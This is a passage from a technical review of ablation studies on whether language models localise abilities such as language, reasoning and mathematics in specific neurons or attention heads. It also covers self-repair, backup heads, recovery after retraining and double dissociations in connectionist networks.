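| Formal reasoning | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the clearest case of a localised ability. Disabling neurons important for one language task harmed other language tasks 44 times as much as it harmed reasoning tasks. The case is weakest for social reasoning, where neither comparison in the ablation tests reached statistical significance (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

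The overall averages count every pair of tasks equally. Because 20 of the 46 tasks test formal reasoning, 190 of the 290 pairs within domains, or about two-thirds, come from that domain. The average loss of 25.9 points within domains therefore mostly reflects arithmetic, logic and code. If each domain counts equally, the average falls to 19.1 points, which is still much larger than the loss across domains.

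The choice of replacement value greatly affects how much accuracy falls on physical and social reasoning, as it does for language. In one 32-billion-parameter model, disabling physical-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 14.9 points with counterfactual ablation but by only 1.8 points with mean ablation. The corresponding losses for social reasoning were 5.6 and 1.9 points. The main results use counterfactual ablation, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so they are better evidence that these neurons can change the model's answer than that the model needs them.

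Disabling more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective. In the same model, disabling 5% of the neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The rubber-band example, in which the model kept its physics but lost its grammar or the reverse, also involved disabling 5% of the neurons, although the researchers set those to zero. This intervention was much larger than the one behind the main results.

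### Could the wording of the tasks explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. For instance, physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use similar neurons for tasks in the same domain without doing similar reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It answered both versions of a question correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. Guessing would get 25%, and GPT-2 fell below that on reasoning because it tended to prefer the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the other domains, but when the researchers left out the language tasks, the separation between the remaining domains was small and only borderline significant. They conclude that the separation depends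 on the model being able to do the tasks.

This is a rough control, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability. If a model barely distinguishes the two versions of a question, its attribution scores may also be mostly noise. By Han and colleagues' own measure of effect size, the effect in GPT-2 was about half that in the weakest large model (0.37 compared with 0.68), though they call it an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models. Comparing checkpoints of a single large model would be better, because it could show whether the sets separate as the model learns to do the tasks.

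The researchers also sorted the tasks into four groups, using either neuron overlap or the similarity of the prompts' text, and compared the groups with the four domains. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of textual similarity, from a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and one based on word counts scored 0.12.

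In a regression that accounted for similarity in meaning, belonging to the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with the sentence-based measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three others. Part of the apparent effect of domain therefore seems to come from similar content.

These controls compare only the questions. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so some shared neurons may help produce a type of answer. Arithmetic tasks require numbers as answers, for example, while many physical tasks require one of two words, such as "floats" or "sinks". This is an inference, and it is unlikely to explain all the shared neurons, because arithmetic tasks also shared neurons with code tasks, whose answers are often words.

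Han and colleagues suggest that the separation develops because mixed neurons could let different kinds of information interfere with each other while the model processes a passage, and could let learning in one domain disrupt what the model had learned in another. They add that saving energy, a common explanation for specialised brain regions, can't be the reason, since the training objective doesn't penalise active neurons. But they studied only finished models, so the role of interference during training remains a hypothesis.

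### Languages, code and academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues tested three smaller models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and separately compared four groups of academic subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They ranked the neurons by domain share and set the top 2% for each domain to zero.

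In the comparison of languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had more than 60% of their activity in a single domain. Disabling the neurons concentrated in one domain raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats more in the three models than disabling random neurons did. The loss on other domains hardly changed. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss on Chinese text rose by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.013. The typical probability of the correct Chinese token therefore fell by a factor of more than 5,000. Disabling only 0.5% of the neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

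The neurons in these sets were spread throughout each model, with at least one neuron from the language and code sets in every block of 128 consecutive neurons. The order in which neurons are numbered in an ordinary MLP doesn't affect what the network computes, so there is little reason to expect specialised neurons to sit side by side, as specialised cells do in the brain.

Neurons showed much weaker preferences for academic subjects than for languages. No neuron had a share above 60%, and 99% had shares below about 39%, where 25% means no preference. Disabling a subject's set lowered accuracy on that subject's questions by an average of 0.12 to 0.18, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and on other subjects' questions by 0.03 to 0.08. Armstrong and colleagues call these damage matrices flat, which seems too strong because the harm to a set's own subject was up to 2.4 times the harm to the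 others. Still, the damage was far less selective than it was for languages. The elementary-science set was an important exception to the averages. Disabling it harmed every subject, which suggests that its neurons support question answering in general.

Even the clearest sets of neurons affected more than the domain they were named after. Disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling random neurons did, although the problems were in English. Disabling the English neurons had a large effect in only one model, Llama-3.2-3B, where the drop was 13.3 points. The neurons selected for their response to code are therefore also necessary for much of the model's mathematics.

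### Did the training data decide which neurons specialise?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that specialised neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Their reasoning resembles an account of learning without interference. Chinese and English text consist of largely different tokens, so training on Chinese mostly changes weights not used for English. Biology and physics texts share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on one changes many of the weights used for the other.

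This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from finished models, without training any models on different data. They explain differences in the Chinese sets in the same way. Disabling the Chinese neurons lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on the mathematical problems by 10 points but had almost no effect on Mistral-7B's. They attribute this to the amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training data, which they presumed but did not measure.

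Their two comparisons differ in the tests used as well as the tokens. They measured how well the model predicted every token of a text for languages and code, but how often it chose the right answer to a multiple-choice question for academic subjects. A neuron that helps with biology terms throughout a passage might matter for the first test but not the second.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train two small models on the same texts, but replace every token in one model's biology texts with a duplicate token used nowhere else. The content and grammar would stay the same. If biology neurons appeared only in the model with separate tokens, the explanation based on distinct tokens would have much stronger support. Urdshals and Urdshals ran this general kind of experiment with list sorting.

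### Can both studies be right?

The choice of domains accounts for part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues grouped tasks by the kind of reasoning they require, while Armstrong and colleagues grouped questions by subject. Answering questions about anatomy and history may require many of the same operations, such as understanding the question and recalling a fact. A model could therefore have separate neurons for language and arithmetic but shared neurons for anatomy and history.

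Both studies found a link between code and mathematics. Han and colleagues placed arithmetic and code in the same domain because both depend on the same brain network, and found that the two shared neurons. Armstrong and colleagues found that neurons selected for code were necessary for solving mathematical problems. The link is one of the more convincing results in this area because the studies used different models and methods.

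The measures also pick out different neurons. Suppose a neuron's average activity is 5 on both arithmetic and biology questions, so its domain share is 50% for each. Within each subject, its activity is 6 on some questions and 4 on others, but this difference affects the model's answer only in arithmetic. If the gradient is 0.5 for arithmetic and 0 for biology, the neuron's attribution scores are (6 − 4) × 0.5 = 1 and (6 − 4) × 0 = 0. Han and colleagues might include this neuron in an arithmetic set, while Armstrong and colleagues would see no sign of specialisation. Their finding that no neuron is highly selective for a subject therefore doesn't rule out neurons that matter for only one subject. They acknowledge that a gradient-based method might find neurons theirs missed.

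The studies also disabled neurons differently. Han and colleagues replaced the values of 0.1% of neurons with misleading ones, whereas Armstrong and colleagues set 2% to zero. We therefore can't safely compare the sizes of the effects directly, but the ratios suggest a smaller gap between the findings than the papers' conclusions do. In Han and colleagues' models, disabling social-reasoning neurons harmed social tasks 4.0 times as much as it harmed other tasks, but only 2.1 times as much as disabling other domains' neurons harmed social tasks. The highest ratio for academic subjects was 2.4. Both studies found sharp separation for language and much weaker separation for some kinds of knowledge or reasoning.

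Model size could also be part of the explanation, since the largest model in one study has less than a third as many parameters as the smallest in the other. Both studies included Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters in one study and 32 and 72 billion in the other. Applying both methods to the whole Qwen2.5 family would show whether model size or the choice of measure matters more.

### A handful of attention heads

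Both these studies concern MLP neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for specialised attention heads instead. It tests six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming.

Because very few heads matter, the method can find them by disabling several at once instead of testing each one separately. Suppose a model has eight heads, and only head 6 matters for a task. Disabling heads 5, 6, 7 and 8 lowers accuracy, disabling heads 3, 4, 7 and 8 does not, and disabling heads 2, 4, 6 and 8 does. Only head 6 fits all three results, so finding it takes three tests instead of eight.

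Real results are noisier, and several heads may matter at once. Bair and colleagues therefore disabled many random groups of heads and looked for the scores x that minimise

(1 ÷ 2M) × ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ × Σ|xⱼ|.

Here M is the number of tests, y lists the accuracy in each one, and Φ records which heads were off. β₀ is the estimated accuracy with every head working, and xⱼ is the estimated effect of disabling head j. The first term favours scores that predict the measured accuracies, and the second pushes most scores to zero. The method assumes that the effects of disabling several heads roughly add up, which would fail if, for instance, one head could replace another.

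In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 heads, disabling the five heads that a search scored as most harmful to remove lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by an average of 40.6 percentage points. The average on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. The search took 100 tests, compared with 5,120 for a method that repeatedly disabled each head in turn and selected the most important one. Disabling the heads found by the slower method lowered accuracy on the word problems by 55.4 points.

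Two of the heads accounted for most of the damage. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. So part of what looks like a localised mathematical ability may be the more basic step of reading the numbers. Consistent with this, the heads that Bair and colleagues selected using word problems mattered even more for plain arithmetic, where removing them lowered the score by 60.2 points.

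The selected heads were necessary for the task but far from sufficient, since the model performed poorly when the researchers kept them and disabled most of the others. The selection also varied between runs. With 100 tests, the method found on average one of the two most important heads and a third of the top five, as ranked by disabling each head separately.

Some heads mattered for almost everything. Disabling one in the second layer of the same Llama model lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and left them out of the task-specific sets. This is a reasonable way to look for specialised heads, but it partly explains why disabling those sets did little damage to other abilities.

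A head can specialise in a type of test. In two smaller Llama models, disabling a single head reduced accuracy to chance on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and a similar test of hazardous knowledge, but did not lower the average score on three other benchmarks. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles the format of the questions rather than their subject. Armstrong and colleagues took many of their subject questions from MMLU, so such components could make different subjects appear to depend on the same parts of a model.

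### Searching for language and social reasoning with a localiser

Neuroscientists often find a specialised brain region with a *localiser*, a comparison between material that requires an ability and similar material that does not. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that AlKhamissi's team identified a small set of units that respond selectively to language, and that disabling these units significantly impaired performance on language tasks. Han and colleagues describe their results for reasoning as mixed.

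Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to other people, was one of the abilities that proved difficult to localise in an earlier test. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, suspected that the test had used too few examples, so they generated 1,400 short texts based on material from brain-scanning studies. In one, a character has a false belief about where his keys are because he doesn't know that somebody has moved them. A matching text about an out-of-date printed bus timetable involves false information but no false belief.

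The researchers tested whether each unit's activity differed between the two kinds of text. They then set the most selective units, at most 1% of the total, to zero in 20 models. As a control, they disabled the same number of the least selective units. They tested the models on theory of mind and on pragmatic language, which includes understanding irony and other implied meanings.

Disabling the selective units reliably lowered performance on both kinds of task, and by slightly more than disabling the least selective units, which served as the control. On the scale of Tsvilodub and colleagues' statistical model, theory-of-mind performance dropped by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control, so the control must have caused a drop about three-quarters as large. The difference may be small because of their choice of units. They recorded the output of whole layers, so each unit is one dimension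 of the residual stream, and setting it to zero erases what many earlier components have added to it.

The evidence that these units specialise in social reasoning is weaker still. Disabling them did not reliably lower performance on two general language benchmarks, but the researchers could not establish that it harmed pragmatic tasks more than those benchmarks. In another test, disabling the units had a similar effect on tasks that require keeping track of moving objects. Stories about false beliefs often require this too, so the units may partly track where things are.

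Only the localisers based on beliefs in stories and in economic games clearly did more harm than the control. The localiser based on deceit and irony did not, although it should have been the most relevant to pragmatic language. Together with the small effects that Han and colleagues found, these results suggest that social reasoning in language models is less localised than grammar or arithmetic, or that researchers have not yet found the right way to divide it up.

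### Modules that a method creates by design

Researchers can also let an algorithm choose the domains. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into groups and, at the same time, divided a varied collection of texts into matching groups. Their algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to the group that most improves the score

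activity of neurons on the texts in their own group × balance between the sizes of the groups.

The balance term prevents the algorithm from scoring well by creating one huge group and many tiny ones. With ten groups, the algorithm found modules that the researchers gave labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. With twenty, some of these split into narrower modules, such as creative, formal and professional writing.

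In the 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier given only the average activity of ten groups of neurons identified the category of a new text 75% of the time, compared with 71% for groups from a standard clustering method. But Yu and colleagues required every neuron to belong to exactly one group, so the groups would have been separate even if most neurons served several functions. They also chose the number of groups. Because the algorithm places neurons with the texts that activate them most, the strong activity within each group is partly a product of the method.

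The study's main analysis relies on neuron activity and includes no ablation. It therefore shows that researchers can sort neurons into meaningful groups by selectivity, but not that removing the writing module would harm a model's writing most.

### Do larger models localise abilities more?

Abilities may become more localised as models grow, because a larger network has room for more specialised components. Armstrong and colleagues report such a trend. Disabling the neurons specific to a language caused average damage of 1.82 nats in the smallest model, 2.19 in the next and 3.37 in the largest.

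However, the three models come from different companies, so differences in training could explain the increase equally well. Much of the increase may also come from a single result, the 8.58 nats for Chinese in the largest model. Without Chinese, that model's average falls from 3.37 to about 1.63 nats ((4 × 3.37 − 8.58) ÷ 3), which is below the four-domain averages of both smaller models. Those averages still include Chinese, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it shows how much the trend depends on one domain in one model. The proportion of highly selective neurons also did not rise steadily with model size.

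Bair and colleagues also state that larger models localise abilities more strongly, and they tested three sizes within each of two families. Their own results give the claim only partial support. The table lists the percentage points of accuracy lost after disabling five heads:

| Ability | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
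| Code | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Swearing | 73.0 | 36.0 | 80.0 | 21.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| Rhyming | 32.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

The loss rises at every step in only two of the eight comparisons, code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. Rhyming in Llama shows the opposite trend. Several figures also vary widely between runs, especially those for swearing. Even a steady rise would be hard to interpret. Five heads are about 1% of the heads in the smallest models but only 0.26% in the largest, so a similar loss in the largest would suggest stronger localisation. But a small model that is poor at a task also has less accuracy to lose.

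The remaining studies show no clear trend with model size. Han and colleagues measured the ratio of damage within domains to damage across them. The ratio hardly changed between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, going from 11.4 to 11.2. It rose from 6.1 to 8.5 between the Mistral models with 24 and 123 billion, but both Mistral models had lower ratios than the two Qwen models. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable difference between small, medium and large models in how much their social units mattered. In the ten-group analysis by Yu and colleagues, activity within modules was highest in the middle-sized model.

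How localised abilities are may depend more on what a model can do than on its size. GPT-2 showed little separation between kinds of reasoning it could not do. Larger models can usually do more, so comparing finished models can't easily distinguish the effect of ability from that of size.

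## When does removing a component fail to remove its function?

Disabling 2% of a language model's neurons can destroy its ability to predict Chinese text while barely affecting its English, but many ablations do far less than researchers expect. The network may never have needed the ablated components, or the remaining components may compensate for the loss, either immediately or after further training. Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate modules.

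### Selective neurons that the network doesn't need

Tang and colleagues found their language neurons with a method called LAPE. As *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes it, LAPE counts how often each neuron is active in each language and converts the frequencies into shares that add up to 1. It computes the entropy of these shares, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity. For example, a neuron active on 40% of Vietnamese tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.64, while a neuron equally active in all three has an entropy of 1.10. LAPE discards neurons that are rarely active in any language and selects those with the lowest entropy from the rest.

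This procedure does not depend on what a neuron's output does. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether the selected neurons were necessary in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They set the neurons to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing two other sets of the same size. One set was random, drawn separately for each language. The other came from their own method, which divides the model's output score among the neurons according to how much each contributed, then picks neurons whose contributions to one language include occasional very large values. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in the language each set was meant to affect.

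| Neurons disabled | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by activity (LAPE) | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Chosen at random | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Chosen by contribution (CRANE) | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14.9 |

In every language, disabling the neurons chosen by activity hurt performance less than disabling random ones, and disabling the Vietnamese set slightly improved the score. The likely reason, inferred from how LAPE works, is that a random set includes neurons that every language uses, whereas LAPE favours neurons that are inactive most of the time.

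Removing Le and Li's own sets of neurons did more damage, but the damage was not always specific to the target language. Removing their Chinese set lowered the Chinese score less than removing the random neurons did, and it lowered the English and Vietnamese scores more than the Chinese score. Removing their English set lowered the Vietnamese score by 9.1 points, nearly as much as it lowered the English score. The Chinese and Vietnamese scores also had little room to fall. The intact model scored only 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese, and guessing scores 25% because all three tests offer four possible answers.

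Activity may still be useful for finding necessary neurons. Armstrong and colleagues severely damaged a model's Chinese by removing neurons chosen by activity, and they point out that Le and Li tested one model family and three languages. The two studies also used different tests, and a model that can no longer predict Chinese text well may still choose the right answer from four options.

The effect of changing neurons' activity can also depend on the prompt. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that changing the activity of language neurons made a model much more likely to write in the corresponding language under two prompts, but had little effect for most languages under two others. The latter two prompts may have already activated the relevant neurons by naming the language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual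 Large Language Models* (2026) identifies English neurons whose average activity on English text is negative. A method that only counts how often a neuron's activity is positive could miss them.

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much an image recognition network needed it. Leavitt and Morcos later penalised selectivity during training and found that they could often reduce it without lowering accuracy. According to *The Hydra Effect*, they also proposed ablation as the gold standard of evidence about what a component does. However, one weakness of ablation is that the rest of the network can respond to it.

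### How the rest of the network responds

*The Hydra Effect* examined a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person played. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A component's *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to the logit of the highest-scoring token. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component, including the effect of any resulting changes in later components.

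In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later components of information. To find out why, the researchers ran the model normally and recorded the direct effect of every layer. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and recorded the direct effects again. Earlier layers can't react to this replacement, so any change in the direct effects of other layers had to be a response from later ones.

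In the paper's examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after the ablation of single attention heads on ordinary text. Their measure is

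self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many late heads, across several model families and sizes. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted a token better without the head.

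Some of this repair happens even if no other component changes its output. Just before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, S′, and every other contribution grows. For a head in the last layer whose direct effect disappears,

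change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 12, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets nearly half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. The rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small model, zero ablation reduced S on every token they examined, while resample ablation reduced it on 91%.

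Another source of self-repair is *erasure*, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. If component P adds 1 to a logit and component N responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Ablating P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons, which varied between prompts. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

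Rescaling and erasure can occur even when no other component can perform the ablated one's function. In the example with P and N, the network lost everything the pair contributed. The ablation understates how much P contributed, but it correctly measures how much the network loses without P. Someone who wants to remove a function has more reason to worry about another component taking it over.

### Backups, or counterweights?

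The best-known example of other components taking over from removed ones comes from GPT-2. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three *name-mover heads* copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of the correct name normally exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

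A backup like this is hard to find in an intact network. If it is completely dormant, ablating it changes nothing, which is also true of a component that plays no part in the task. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activity, gradient and individual ablation in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their own method removes the main heads first and measures how much each remaining head's importance grows:

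score = effect of ablating the head without the main heads − effect of ablating it with them present.

A backup head whose effect rises from 0.02 to 0.50 would score 0.48, while a head with an effect of 0.50 in both conditions would score 0. In GPT-2, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best standard attribution method tested and 50% for guessing.

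Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the model's performance. The method then ranked backups correctly only about 40% of the time, so the backups were responding to the loss of the main heads in particular, and not just to damage in general. When the main heads were removed and the heads the method had selected were held at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that the selected heads were compensating. However, a researcher must already know the main set to use the method. Self-repair is also a problem for gradient-based methods. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) documents self-repair among attention scores in five models, and its correction raises the attributions of the scores with the strongest self-repair.

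Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They argue that these components respond to the main signal all the time, and that an ablation merely changes the signal's strength. They write this strength as λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes the two possible answers, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. A later component's contribution is then

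E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

Suppose a component's own contribution is 2 and its γ is −2. In the intact model it contributes 2 − 2 = 0 and looks dormant. When an ablation brings λ to 0, it contributes 2 and appears to have switched on, although it followed the same rule throughout. This suggests that Gong and colleagues' dormant backups could be counterweights whose two terms happen to cancel in the intact model.

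To test the rule, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that most affected the verdict. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model), whereas a switch would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task also followed the rule, all as counterweights.

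This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these tasks, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They also selected the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, while Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling contributed substantially on ordinary text.

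Because all components share the residual stream, the best place to change a function may also differ from where it normally happens. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between where a standard tracing method located facts in a language model and where editing the weights changed those facts most successfully. One plausible reason is that a layer can overwrite what another layer has added to the stream. An edit that works this way changes the model's answer but may leave the original mechanism in place, so a successful edit does not show that the function has been removed.

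### Functions that return with retraining

All the compensation described so far happens while the weights stay fixed. A network may also recover through further training, and update competition suggests why. In the earlier example with two one-weight routes, the slower route B stopped at 0.2 because the faster route A had removed the error. Permanently deleting A brings back an error of 0.8, so B starts to learn again. It passes 0.9 after 20 more steps, compared with 22 when starting from zero.

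B's leftover ability hardly speeds up learning in that example, but it can help more in a deeper network. In the two-layer version of the head-start example, B started at 0.01 and ended at 0.333. After A is deleted, B would need only about 43% as long to reach 0.9 as it would have needed from 0.01. This follows from the growth formula for a two-layer route, in which a larger output grows faster.

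Thomas and Richardson tested recovery in the versions of their past-tense network that had learned the task. They deleted 75% of the connections in the direct route, the indirect route or both, then retrained each network for 500 passes through the data. The number in brackets is how many hidden units the indirect route had.

| Network | After damage to the direct route | After damage to the indirect route |
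|---|---|---|
| Emergent (20) | Slow, incomplete recovery | Slow, incomplete recovery |
| Emergent (100) | Fast recovery | Slower but complete recovery |
| Pre-specified (100) | Permanent loss of regular verbs | Slow, incomplete recovery of exceptions |
| Redundant (100) | Little damage | Incomplete recovery of exceptions |

With both routes damaged, every network except the pre-specified one recovered strongly on regular verbs. The pre-specified network and the larger emergent one recovered better on exceptions than the other two. Overall, the larger emergent network recovered best. Thomas and Richardson attribute this to cooperation between its routes, which could combine whatever resources remained. In the redundant network, only the more confident route determined each answer.

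The pre-specified network failed on regular verbs because, after damage to the direct route, the indirect route won the competition to produce the answer, even though it had trained only on exceptions. The failure therefore reflects how the network chose between its modules as well as their pre-assigned roles. A pre-specified network with separate outputs, or one that could learn to adjust the competition, might recover better.

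In children with early damage to one side of the brain, which side was damaged affects the course of language recovery but not the final level. Thomas and Richardson's larger emergent network showed the same pattern, while their pre-specified network recovered poorly, more like adults with aphasia. They suggest that the brain's plasticity or available resources may change with age. The simulations didn't test this, because they kept plasticity constant, but they do show that a network can match the recovery seen in children without keeping a complete spare copy of each function.

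Training can also change which components a language model needs, even when none have been removed. Le and Li identified language neurons in a base model, then disabled the same neurons in its chat version, which had received further training. Disabling the English neurons lowered the base model's English score by 11.0 points, but the chat model's by only 3.1. For the Vietnamese neurons, the drop was 14.9 points in the base model and 12.0 in the chat model. So the chat model seemed to depend much less on the original English neurons, but only slightly less on the Vietnamese ones.

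Further training may also increase a network's ability to compensate. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model to supply the right name and tracked self-repair for one of its name-mover heads. Self-repair grew roughly steadily at first and then changed abruptly. The paper suggests that the number of backup heads had increased, partly because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though, because the model in *The Hydra Effect* showed self-repair and was trained without dropout.

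Neither of these experiments measures relearning after removal. To measure it, researchers would have to delete the neurons permanently, retrain the model and count how many examples it needs to regain the ability. They would then compare that count with the number needed by a similar model that never had the ability. If the damaged model learned much faster, useful traces must have survived the deletion. A second ablation could then show whether the function had returned to the neighbours of the deleted neurons or moved elsewhere.

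### A clean dissociation without a module

Ablation can also suggest more separation than a network has. Neuropsychologists have often treated a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, analysed one in a network with no separable components for the two functions. The network mapped a written word to its meaning, and then mapped the meaning to a pronunciation. A group of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the correct meaning.

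Damage near the spelling input mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while damage to the connections leading to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections but depended on them to different degrees, which is enough to produce a double dissociation. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this model, so the clean-up units could help them more.

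Plaut also found that lesions of the same size varied in their effects, and that different random lesions to the same set of connections could even produce opposite deficits. A researcher who saw only two damaged networks, one worse at abstract words and the other at concrete words, might conclude that each had lost a different module. Comparing many lesions would reveal the mistake. Ablation studies face a similar risk if they rely on a single random control or report only their most striking case.

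Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that Plaut's result reflects a different use of terms more than a disagreement about what networks can do. He and Nick Chater had found that large networks with fully shared processing produce only single dissociations under most kinds of damage. Regular words survive better than irregular ones because they support one another during training. Earlier demonstrations of double dissociations in shared systems had mostly used very small networks, in which single neurons could act as modules.

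Bullinaria also describes a *resource artefact*, which can create a double dissociation when two tasks depend on the same resource in different ways. Suppose two copies of a network lose different proportions of their units:

| Damage | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A loses 20% of its units | 90% | 70% |
| Copy B loses 60% of its units | 20% | 40% |

A double dissociation between two damaged copies of a network can rule out a single shared pool of units only if each copy does better than the other on one of the tasks. Suppose copy A does better at task 1 than at task 2, copy B does better at task 2 than at task 1, and copy B is worse than copy A at both. This counts as a double dissociation, but one pool could explain it if copy B is more heavily damaged and task 1 tolerates light damage well and then collapses, while task 2 declines gradually.

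Le and Li's results show why this check is useful. Removing their English set harmed English more than Vietnamese (11.0 points compared with 9.1), and removing their Vietnamese set harmed Vietnamese more than English (14.9 compared with 10.6). This is a double dissociation, but removing either set harmed English almost equally. The evidence that the sets have different functions therefore comes almost entirely from Vietnamese, where removing the Vietnamese set did much more harm than removing the English set.

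Even passing this check doesn't prove that modules exist. Bullinaria accepts that damage spread across a fully shared network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency protects the first group and regularity the second. A language model's domains also differ in how common and how regular they are in its training data, so the same explanation could apply to some of its dissociations.

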